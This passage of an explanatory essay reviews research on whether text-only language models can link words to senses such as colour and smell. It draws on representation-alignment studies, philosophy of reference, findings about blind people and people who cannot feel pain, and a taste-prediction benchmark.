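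With three smells matched one to one, Γ is 1/3 for each chosen pairing and 0 for the rest. In the jar example, the correct matching has a mismatch of 0. Swapping cinnamon and clove gives 0.44, because they are at similar distances from lemon, while swapping clove and lemon gives 4. Mistakes are therefore most likely between neighbours. For the eight hues, all sixteen matchings have a mismatch of 0, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

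Finding the best match is hard when there are many items. A search can settle on a match that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better.

### Colours

Connecting what a model learned from text to a new sense can work only if the text contains the right structure. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for the structure of colour in three text-only models. Using 330 colour chips named by 51 Americans, they calculated the average position of each of the 18 most common names in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly tracks how different two colours look. They then compared the distances between these positions with the distances between the models' embeddings of the names.

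The best rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.33, depending on the model, and they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the models had picked up part of the structure. The researchers also fitted a linear map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, from embeddings to colours. It explained roughly three quarters of the variation beyond what a map could explain with shuffled colours, but simple counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well. The test was also fairly easy, because a held-out chip usually shared its name with chips used to fit the map.

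Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023). They used ratings of how different 93 colours look from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes. For each comparison, the researchers made 500 attempts to find the match with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost, and used the colours' identities only afterwards, to check the matches. They also tested two standard colour-difference formulas, one based on amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB) and one on CIELAB.

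| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's ratings were enough to identify 85 of the 93 colours with no anchors, whereas guessing would match about 1%. This also means that people's colour judgements are much less symmetrical than eight evenly spaced hues. The CIELAB formula's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's, but it matched only four colours. A high correlation, like those in most studies of models and the senses, therefore doesn't show that anyone could use the structure to match names to things.

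GPT-4 may not have learned this from text alone, since Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that its training may have included images. It also received the colours as hex codes, which contain measurements that words for smells do not. GPT-3.5 is probably the fairest comparison for a text-only system, and it mostly confused each colour with similar ones.

The same team has used the method to compare groups of people. In the University of Tokyo's press release, the researchers say they still need to match individuals. A sceptical reply, IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, points out that the method analyses relations between colour experiences and doesn't test whether two people have the same experience of one object. Two people could match perfectly and still differ in sensory quality if the structure were symmetrical, as it is for the eight hues.

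Descriptions can lose detail even when people are looking at what they describe. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how people judged materials by eye with how they described them. The judgments and descriptions agreed on broad categories but didn't match item by item. If the same is true of smell, a model that remembered every description perfectly could tell spices from cheeses but still confuse one spice with another.

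### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers had already used paired examples to connect vision and language models. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear map could carry a vision model's output into a language model well enough for it to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Ngo and Kim reported in 2024 that models of sound also line up roughly with language models after a linear map. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) cite both results in support of their proposal that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, because the hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same things.

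Part of their case is mathematical. They consider networks that learn which things tend to turn up together, and show that under certain conditions the best embeddings satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + a constant

where P(a, b) is the chance of meeting *a* and *b* close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the chances of meeting each. If cinnamon and apples occur together four times as often as they would by coincidence, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Pictures and descriptions then occur together at the same rates, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same structure. As a check, the researchers built one arrangement of colours from photographs and another from text, and both looked roughly like the arrangement that people perceive.

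In a footnote, Huh and colleagues apply the idea to Molyneux's question. They predict that a newly sighted person would fail at first but would easily connect sight with touch after some visual experience, and they cite the experiment by Held's team as support. They likewise expect language models to achieve some grounding in vision even without paired data, so pairs would mainly save time. The children's results fit the prediction but can't confirm that the senses can be connected without pairs, since the children had plenty of them.

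Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that each event has one description is the weak point. They doubt that language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and note that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Where one kind of data contains less information, they expect agreement to be limited to the information the two share. For smell, the limit would be how much text can convey.

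The agreement Huh and colleagues measured was also small. For each of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Stronger language models scored higher, but the best score was 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 is a strong result with some noise or a weak one.

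### Matching pictures to words without pairs

If the structures agree, it should be possible to match them without anchors. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with categories such as cats and aeroplanes. They averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures of each category, averaged a language model's embeddings of several phrases about it, and looked for the matching between the two sets of averages with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost.

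With ten categories, a computer can check all 3.6 million possible matches. Most pairs of models beat the 10% expected from guessing, and the best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80% on one set of pictures and 100% on another. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so this is good evidence that pictures and text share some structure. Accuracy also depended heavily on the quality of the search. In one comparison, the methods that always found the best-scoring match got all ten categories right, while three methods that almost never found it averaged between 19% and 38%.

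Accuracy fell as the groups of categories grew, especially beyond about 40 categories, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to pick groups on which the models agreed. They mention symmetry as one reason, since several matches can fit about equally well.

Having the pictures sorted into categories beforehand also helped a good deal. When the researchers had a program group the pictures by similarity instead, the best combination of models labelled 51% of them correctly. That is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, even though no one had told the system what any picture showed.

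### Whether the agreement survives more data

The main criticism of the hypothesis is that 1,024 pictures are too few to test it. In so small a collection, two models can agree on the nearest neighbour of a car because there is only one other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures. The score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a large collection, the vision model tends to find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

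The agreement did hold steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection. In a collection of 15 million pictures, that is 150,000 pictures, so this is agreement about broad categories. They saw the same pattern with video and with sound recordings. Longer captions improved agreement only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The researchers also found that, among recent language models, stronger ones no longer agree better with vision models.

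Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, dispute this last finding. They tested 21 language models and found that the trend continues when the captions are accurate and describe what is visible. With detailed captions written by people, a model's score on a general knowledge exam correlated at 0.66 with its agreement with a vision model, compared with 0.46 for the noisier Wikipedia captions. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length only reduced the correlation to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

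Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't show that models agree on fine detail. Even on their best data, pairs of vision and language models scored a little above 0.3, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. Their finding about captions is discouraging for smell, because English descriptions of smells are often brief and name only the source.

They also found that about 100 of the thousands of dimensions a language model uses hold most of what the two kinds of model share. If the shared structure were exact, about a hundred well-spread anchors would be enough to determine it. It is only approximate, so the number needed is probably higher.

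*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models and suggests that the convergence is asymmetrical, with non-language models moving towards the structure of language. If so, agreement between a vision model and a language model may partly reflect the categories people use when they talk, and it wouldn't help with distinctions that people don't talk about.

### Experiments with anchors

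Patel and Pavlick gave text-only models a few grounded examples. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, describe the result as showing that such models can generalise concepts like spatial directions, and so reason about "left" and "right" without having moved through a space. Directions are a good candidate for this because someone who knows that left is the opposite of right can work out which way left is once told which way right is.

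The most direct recent test is by Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the change to a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. This change is a list of numbers called the word's J-lens vector. They then looked for a rotation (with reflections allowed) that would map one model's vectors onto another's, using some words as anchors to find it and the rest to test it.

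In one experiment, researchers used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to the part of Qwen3-VL-2B that handles images. Qwen3-VL represents each patch of a picture with 1,024 numbers, so that was enough words, in principle, to determine the whole rotation. Neither "dog" nor "elephant" was among them. The researchers subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then identified an elephant in the photograph. When they put two dogs side by side and changed the representation of only one half, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, averaged over four language models and 24 pairs of objects.

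Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, though, so its training had already connected images with words. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted each rotation on fewer than 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. The language models' vectors raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold on average, and the effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models.

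But on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector. Two thirds of it also went to closely related categories, so a nudge towards "beagle" was mostly a nudge towards dogs in general. The classifiers also depended partly on language, since people had chosen and named the 1,000 categories they learned. Vision models trained without such categories didn't line up with language models on this measure. A sensor network that had learned to sort odours into human categories would presumably be easier to connect to a language model than one that had learned only from raw readings.

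### Prompts that bring out a sense

How closely a text-only model's internal states match those of a vision or sound model also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sounds and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The researchers averaged the internal states while the models wrote a 128-token continuation. Asking the models to imagine seeing moved the structure of these averages closer to that of a vision model and away from that of a sound model, and asking them to imagine hearing did the opposite.

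Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, the model wrote that it was a dish popular in Thailand and nearby countries, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to imagine seeing it, the model described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

Adding random visual words to the captions made the agreement worse, so the improvement came from details that suited the scene. The cue had a small practical benefit, raising accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1% on yes-or-no questions about pictures that a model knew only from captions. Still, the experiment suggests that studies that rely on a model's first response to a word underestimate the structure it has learned. The experiment did not include an equivalent cue for smell, such as asking a model to imagine sniffing something.

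### Whether matching structure amounts to reference

Even if a model named every jar correctly after a few anchors, philosophers would still disagree about whether its word "cinnamon" had referred to cinnamon before it had the sensor.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that people use "grounding" for at least five different things and confuse them. One is sensorimotor grounding, a link to perception and action. They think the kind that matters for meaning is referential grounding, by which an internal state is about something in the world. In their view, a state gets referential grounding from the right causal history, and a text-only model can have such a history.

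Coelho Mollo and Millière's best candidates for reference are models fine-tuned with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Because raters know things about the world and judge answers partly by whether they are true, the world helps to shape the model's internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They do not claim that such models understand anything.

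*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects to that last restriction and asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. For the senses, it seems to achieve little. A person who has never smelled cinnamon can refer to it and still fail the test with the jars.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", though neither term picks out an object. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, and it would still be a stamp if someone paid for it to get a letter delivered. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a model can recover many of those relations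 from text, much as an astronomer can work out gravity from the moon's movements.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks one part of the concept of a coconut, what it looks like, but has other parts, much as people who don't know that water is H₂O still have part of the concept of water. This reply works better for stamps than for smells, because the octopus lacks only a small part of the concept of a stamp but a large part of the concept of a smell. Piantadosi and Hill agree that further senses would enrich a model's concepts.

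Some theorists hold that a word's relations to other words determine what it refers to. Eight hues spaced evenly around a colour wheel are a counterexample, since a learner can know every relation among them and still have sixteen equally good ways to assign the names. Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody learns colour words in isolation. "Red" is also related to blood and fire, and "yellow" to lemons, and these links break the symmetry. That seems right, but the learner can use the links only if the new sense also detects things like blood and lemons. A camera can do this, but a model connected to a gas sensor that samples unlabelled jars in a laboratory would have only the relations among the smells.

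A third defence is that speakers inherit reference from their community, as Chalmers's example of Obama's name suggests. Mandelkern and Linzen make this case for language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the debate, reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

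Pavlick argues that the way to settle the matter is to examine the models' representations. The studies of vision suggest that, for broad categories, these representations have the kind of structure that would support a link to the world, but that they have much less of it for fine distinctions. People who think meaning consists in such structure will count this as partial meaning, while those who think it requires a causal link can accept the results without changing their minds.

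### Where the comparison with newly sighted people fails

The patient in Molyneux's question has to learn to see, which may be why Held's patients failed at first. In nearly all the experiments on models, the vision model has already learned from a huge number of images before it is connected to a language model. The human equivalent would be an adult who had seen and touched things all their life but had never connected the two, and no such person exists.

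Molyneux's man had also held a cube himself, while a language model has only read what other people wrote about cubes. If he fails to recognize a cube by sight, the reason can't be that he never felt its corners, but a model may fail because the detail it needed was missing from the text.

Other experiments start with a model that has already learned from captioned pictures, an advantage no patient has. In *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision*, Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) set out to answer a revised version of Molyneux's question. They tried to teach one such model, CLIP, new objects from written descriptions. One was a moongate, a circular opening in a garden wall. Their program adjusted random noise until CLIP scored it as a match for the description, then trained CLIP's image component on the results. Afterwards, the smaller version of CLIP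 recognised six of ten photographs of moongates, up from none, while its accuracy on a standard set of 1,000 categories fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. With stronger training it recognised all ten, but its general accuracy fell to 50.4%.

This is closer to Harnad's zebra than to Molyneux's cube. CLIP's training had already linked images of circles, stones and walls to their names, so the description only had to combine those concepts. The researchers leave open how much visual knowledge the method needs.

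Newly sighted people also collect anchors without trying. Picking up a cup while looking at it provides one, and they may collect thousands in a week. A model gets only the pairs that someone records, and researchers have barely begun recording them for smell.

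## What people who lack a sense know about it

Newly sighted patients soon learn to match what they see with what they touch. People who stay blind never learn such matches for colour, which they can't touch or hear, so nearly everything they know about it comes from other people's words. People born without a sense are therefore the closest human case of learning about that sense from language.

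Unlike a text-only model, people who lack a sense have a body and other senses, and they learn language by talking with people who share their surroundings and can answer their questions. A blind child may feel the heat of a fire while someone calls the embers red. But people get far less language than a model does. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 30 years hears about 220 million, and a training set of ten trillion words is about 45,000 times as large. So blind people's successes don't prove that a model without a body could do the same, and their failures may not carry over to a model that has read so much more.

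### Colours known only as words

In 1978, the Princeton researcher Gloria Marmor gave blind adults 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as green and gold, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* calls this one of the best early studies of the question. In 2018, Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis asked blind and sighted people to judge how alike named colours were and drew maps from the answers. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, concludes from such work that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. They therefore know much of how colours relate to one another without having seen any.

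Blind people also share many of the associations that sighted people have with colours. Saysani's team later asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to place nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed the answers in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence* and found that the two groups' average answers were very similar. Both groups thought of red as hot and aggressive, for example. Blind people agreed with one another less than sighted people did, however (0.35 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) report that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

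People born blind also understand verbs about seeing and light. Bedny (2019) found that they know a peek is shorter than a stare, a blaze is more intense than a glow, and a flash is less steady than either a blaze or a glow.

Blind people can know facts about colour without using them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, a 2025 study of how blind people rate words, describes earlier work in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

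### Sorting animals by how they look

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) made the most detailed comparison, in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. They tested 20 adults born blind, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and 35 more sighted people online. Participants sorted 30 animals, named on cards in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour, and described each pile.

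The researchers calculated how often participants put each pair of animals in the same pile and correlated the results between groups. They also used Simpson's index, the measure of agreement from the studies of smell words, to measure how consistently sighted people described the piles.

| Sorted by | Sighted people's agreement on descriptions | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group |
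|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though sighted people find it easiest to describe. Sighted people sorted animals into white, pink, black and grey piles, among others, but the blind group's answers showed no such piles. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

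Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers. This works for shape and texture but not for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

Blind people's mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted ones to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so in this case inference was more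 accurate than sight.

Blind people did less well than sighted people on details within a category. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears above cows.

The poor results on colour may have another explanation. Locke thought a blind person who had felt other shapes could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out. Animals may also be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that when blind and sighted people mimed things or listed their features, they differed more on animals than on tools or other objects.

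### Why a stop sign is red

In a second study, Kim's team asked whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. The study had three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people, summarised in Barratt (2021), *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

In one study, blind and sighted participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But when the researchers asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, the groups gave similar answers. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and that two books probably wouldn't.

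The second experiment used made-up objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that served as a source of power. Although nobody had seen or heard of these objects before, blind and sighted people again expected the natural ones, and those whose colour had a purpose, to have consistent colours.

When the researchers asked for explanations, about a third of each group said that natural objects just are the colour they are, and a similar share described processes such as photosynthesis. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention, and a quarter said the colour makes the object easier to see.

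The blind participants were weaker on isolated facts about colour and stronger on reasoning about it, which suggests almost the reverse of a long-held assumption. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that people since Locke have assumed a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

### Word statistics or inference

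Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied to the animal study later in 2019, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They thought Kim, Elli and Bedny had been too quick to dismiss language as the source of blind people's visual knowledge. They took word embeddings from simple programs that predict neighbouring words and have no mechanism for reasoning, and checked, for example, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The embeddings partly reproduced the judgments of blind and sighted people. They also contained information about which animals are related, which blind people would need to infer anything from those relationships. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "sparkle", similarity between embeddings correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's, although the two groups' judgments correlated with each other at 0.90.

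Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al.*, agreed that language is probably a key source of blind people's knowledge, but argued that people learn from it by making inferences. For example, a person who hears that "florbs" are birds can conclude that florbs have wings without first hearing the two words together. Blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings on every dimension, and the embeddings led to errors no person makes, such as predicting that goldfish have feathers.

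A second objection came from Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*. They searched 750 million words of film subtitles for the colours that people mention with the 30 animals in the original study. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "gray elephant". The same reporting bias makes "green banana" common in books. If blind people had learned from descriptions like these, they would have had inconsistent ideas about animal colours, which is what the original study found.

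But blind people's answers didn't follow the subtitles either. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) point out in *Reply to Ostarek et al.* that blind participants were still more likely to give an animal's typical colour than an untypical one. Unlike a program that only counts pairs of words, listeners can tell that the name "Red Lion Hotel" isn't information about lions, and that someone who remarks on a white crow is describing an exception.

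Later work showed that useful colour information lies in less direct patterns. Van Paridon and Lupyan measured where a colour falls on a scale such as cold to hot by comparing its embedding with the difference between the embeddings of the two ends:

position of blue = cos(hot − cold, blue)

In an invented example with two-number word embeddings, "hot" is (0.9, 0.2) and "cold" is (0.1, 0.8), so hot minus cold is (0.8, −0.6). The cosine between this difference and "red" (0.8, 0.3) is about 0.54, which puts red on the hot side. For "blue" (0.3, 0.9) it is about −0.32, which puts blue on the cold side. Real embeddings trained on American fiction predicted the ratings of both sighted and blind people, slightly better for sighted people.

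The researchers then deleted parts of the fiction and retrained the embeddings. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the scale words made no real difference. Removing sentences with words that link the two, such as "ice" for blue and cold, weakened the predictions substantially. This removed 31% of the text, so some of the loss might be due to having less training text. But removing 80% of the text by another rule seems to have done less damage, which suggests that the linking words matter. A sentence about cold seaside air was one of the most useful for moving "blue" towards "cold", although it doesn't mention blue. *Learning about color from language* (2025) reports that embeddings trained on speech and writing also predict blind people's colour associations.

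The latest work in this dispute includes a large language model. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Bright colours help only one object in each pair do its job.

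Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours for things that benefit from having them. Individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind and sighted people's explanations differed. For example, one sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that colours grab a child's attention.

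GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as text-only, though other researchers suspect that images were used in GPT-4's training. The differences between GPT-4's estimates within each pair correlated at 0.60 with blind people's and only 0.23 with sighted people's, so blind people and the model may share a way of learning that sighted people don't need. With 30 pairs, though, chance could easily explain the gap between those two correlations.

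Both sides now accept that language is the source, and that people reason from what they hear. Ostarek and colleagues rightly point out that knowledge of kinds must also come from somewhere, probably language too. The evidence is strongest against the idea that blind people merely track which words occur together. It is much less informative about large language models, which may also have learned to infer. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether they have, because a model that has read so much could give humanlike answers from memory. They note that GPT-4 correctly gives brown as the colour of aardvarks, an arbitrary fact of a kind blind people often don't know.

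Readers should be able to infer something about how a thing smells from the kind of thing it is. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar fruit is a citrus can guess that it smells a bit like lemon. But they can't infer from kind which form of carvone smells of spearmint and which of caraway.

### Smell words without a sense of smell

In *Losing the sense of smell does not disrupt processing of odor words* (2022), Laura Speed, Asifa Majid and colleagues tested whether people need a sense of smell to understand words for smells. They asked people with no sense of smell and people with a normal one to decide whether strings of letters were real words and to judge how similar words were in meaning. They found no evidence that the people without smell did worse on words for odours or tastes. That group remembered odour words better than the other group and rated odour and taste words as more pleasant.

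This counts against the theory that people understand "cinnamon" partly by reactivating the experience of smelling it. But the tests were fairly easy, since a person can recognise "musty" as an English word without knowing much about mustiness. The paper's title also indicates that it concerns the loss of smell, and people who could once smell may still remember what cinnamon was like. Neither people born without smell nor text-only models have that advantage.

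### Other people's pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are in a similar position to people born blind. They can break a bone or burn a hand without feeling pain, and have to learn what hurts from other people's words and reactions. Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested a small group of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006).

When the patients read or heard about painful situations, their ratings of how much each would hurt did not differ from those of people with normal pain. They were also about as likely to see pain in photographs or films of people's faces. But when they watched video clips of events that would cause pain, with no sight or sound of the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings and felt less distress.

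The patients knew how much a described injury hurts, but they underestimated the pain of an event when they had to judge it without the words or grimaces they had in the other tests. A text-only model might well show the same pattern, answering well about a described injury but poorly when nothing in the description signals pain.

Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, a link the researchers didn't find in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who have never felt pain can still recognise it in others and feel for them, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are absent. The patients could draw on fear, grief and nausea to understand that an experience can be bad, while a language model may have nothing comparable.

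### What a perfect score would leave out

None of these groups matched people with the sense on every test. But suppose a woman born blind did answer every question about colour as a sighted person would. She would know the facts about colours and how they relate to one another, but she would never have seen red. She might also be unable to imagine how red looks or, if she gained sight, to pick out a red card by looking. A verbal test can't detect these gaps, because she can answer correctly without the missing abilities or experience.

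In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume held that simple ideas are copies of earlier sensations, so nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted it. He allowed one exception. He thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one would notice the gap if he saw the others arranged from darkest to lightest, and could supply the missing shade from his imagination. Hume considered this case too unusual to make him abandon the rule.

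If the neighbouring shades have a lightness of 40 and 60, anyone, including someone born blind, can work out that the missing one is about 50. Only someone who has seen the neighbouring shades might be able to picture it. Knowing how sensations are related may therefore let people extend their experience, but Hume's example gives no reason to think this knowledge could produce a first sensation. People who have lost their sense of smell are in a similar position to the man in Hume's example, whereas people born without it have no experience of smell to extend.

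People with red-green colour blindness can use colour words much as others do and still see colours differently. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, men with the condition linked colours to much the same emotions as other men did, and named colour patches almost identically. But when Kawakita and colleagues compared judgments of how different colours look from one another, they could match few of colour-blind people's judgments to other people's.

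### Whether Mary learns a fact

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined an extreme case in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary, a colour scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's brains when they see it. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. If he is right, even a complete written science would leave out what seeing red is like.

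Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the ability to recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it, but learns no new fact. These are skills, like riding a bicycle, that nobody acquires by reading even a complete description. On this view, a text-only model that knew everything written about cinnamon would have all the information about its smell but lack these skills. A gas sensor could supply at least one of them, recognition.

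The main problem with the ability reply is that people can see many more shades than they can remember. Someone looking at a particular red knows what it is like, but a minute later may be unable to tell it from a very similar red or imagine it precisely. If so, knowing what a shade is like can't simply consist of being able to recognize and imagine it. Other critics argue that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of factual knowledge.

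According to another reply, Mary learns something, but not a new fact. She already knew about the experience of red under a scientific description, and now she can think about the same thing in a new way, much as someone who knows about the evening star might discover that it is also the morning star. This would explain why the moment seems so informative to her and why the physical account could still be complete. Critics ask why only someone who has had the experience should be able to think about it in this new way.

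Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would be surprised. In his version, her captors try to trick her with a blue banana, but she spots the trick because she knows exactly how her brain would respond to blue and to yellow. He thought people find this hard to accept because they imagine someone who knows a great deal rather than everything.

The studies of blind people can't settle Frank Jackson's argument about Mary, a scientist who has never seen color but knows every physical fact about it, because half of the participants in one study didn't say that bananas were yellow. Mary also knows far more than a language model's training text contains. Jackson later gave up his conclusion and accepted that the physical facts are all the facts, but philosophers still disagree about which step of his original argument is wrong.

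## How well language models predict what people will like

People born blind can learn from words that red is closer to orange than to green, but knowing how sensations compare doesn't show which ones people will enjoy. Hedonic judgments, which are ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant a sensation is, depend on the person as well as the thing. Food companies pay panels of tasters for these ratings. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik et al., 2026) puts the price at about $2,100 for a university panel of 20 people and $18,000 to $85,000 for an outside consumer test. A model that could predict the results from a list of ingredients would save much of that money.

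### Which plant-based food is most like the real thing

TasteBench uses blind tastings run by NECTAR, a nonprofit that compares plant-based foods with animal products. The 215 plant-based foods fall into 24 categories, such as burgers, bacon, milk and yogurt. At least 100 people rated each food, for a total of more than 21,000 evaluations. Tasters tried the meats at restaurants in San Francisco and New York, in simple dishes such as a burger in a bun with lettuce and pickle (Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026, *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats*).

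Pairing up the foods within each category gives 935 pairs. For each pair, a model has to say which food the panel had rated, on average, as more similar to the animal product. Thomas and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen 3.5 to act as expert food scientists and choose. They tried every combination of ingredient lists, nutrition facts and photographs of the food:

| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Pro (% correct) | Qwen 3.5 (% correct) |
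|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| Nutrition facts | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| Photograph | 58.9 | 57.2 |
| Ingredients and nutrition facts | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| Ingredients and photograph | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Nutrition facts and photograph | 61.0 | 57.3 |
| All three | 62.5 | 60.3 |

Gemini scored highest when it was given photographs of the food along with the ingredients. With text alone it scored 62.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The margin of error on each of Gemini's scores is about five points either way, so the photographs may not have helped. Adding nutrition facts to the ingredients and photographs lowered the score, which also suggests that differences this small are mostly noise.

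The highest score of all, 68.3%, came from combining Gemini with a much simpler model. The simpler model gives each food a strength *s*, worked out from its ingredients, nutrition, chemistry and photograph, and turns the difference between two strengths into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s_B* − *s_A*))

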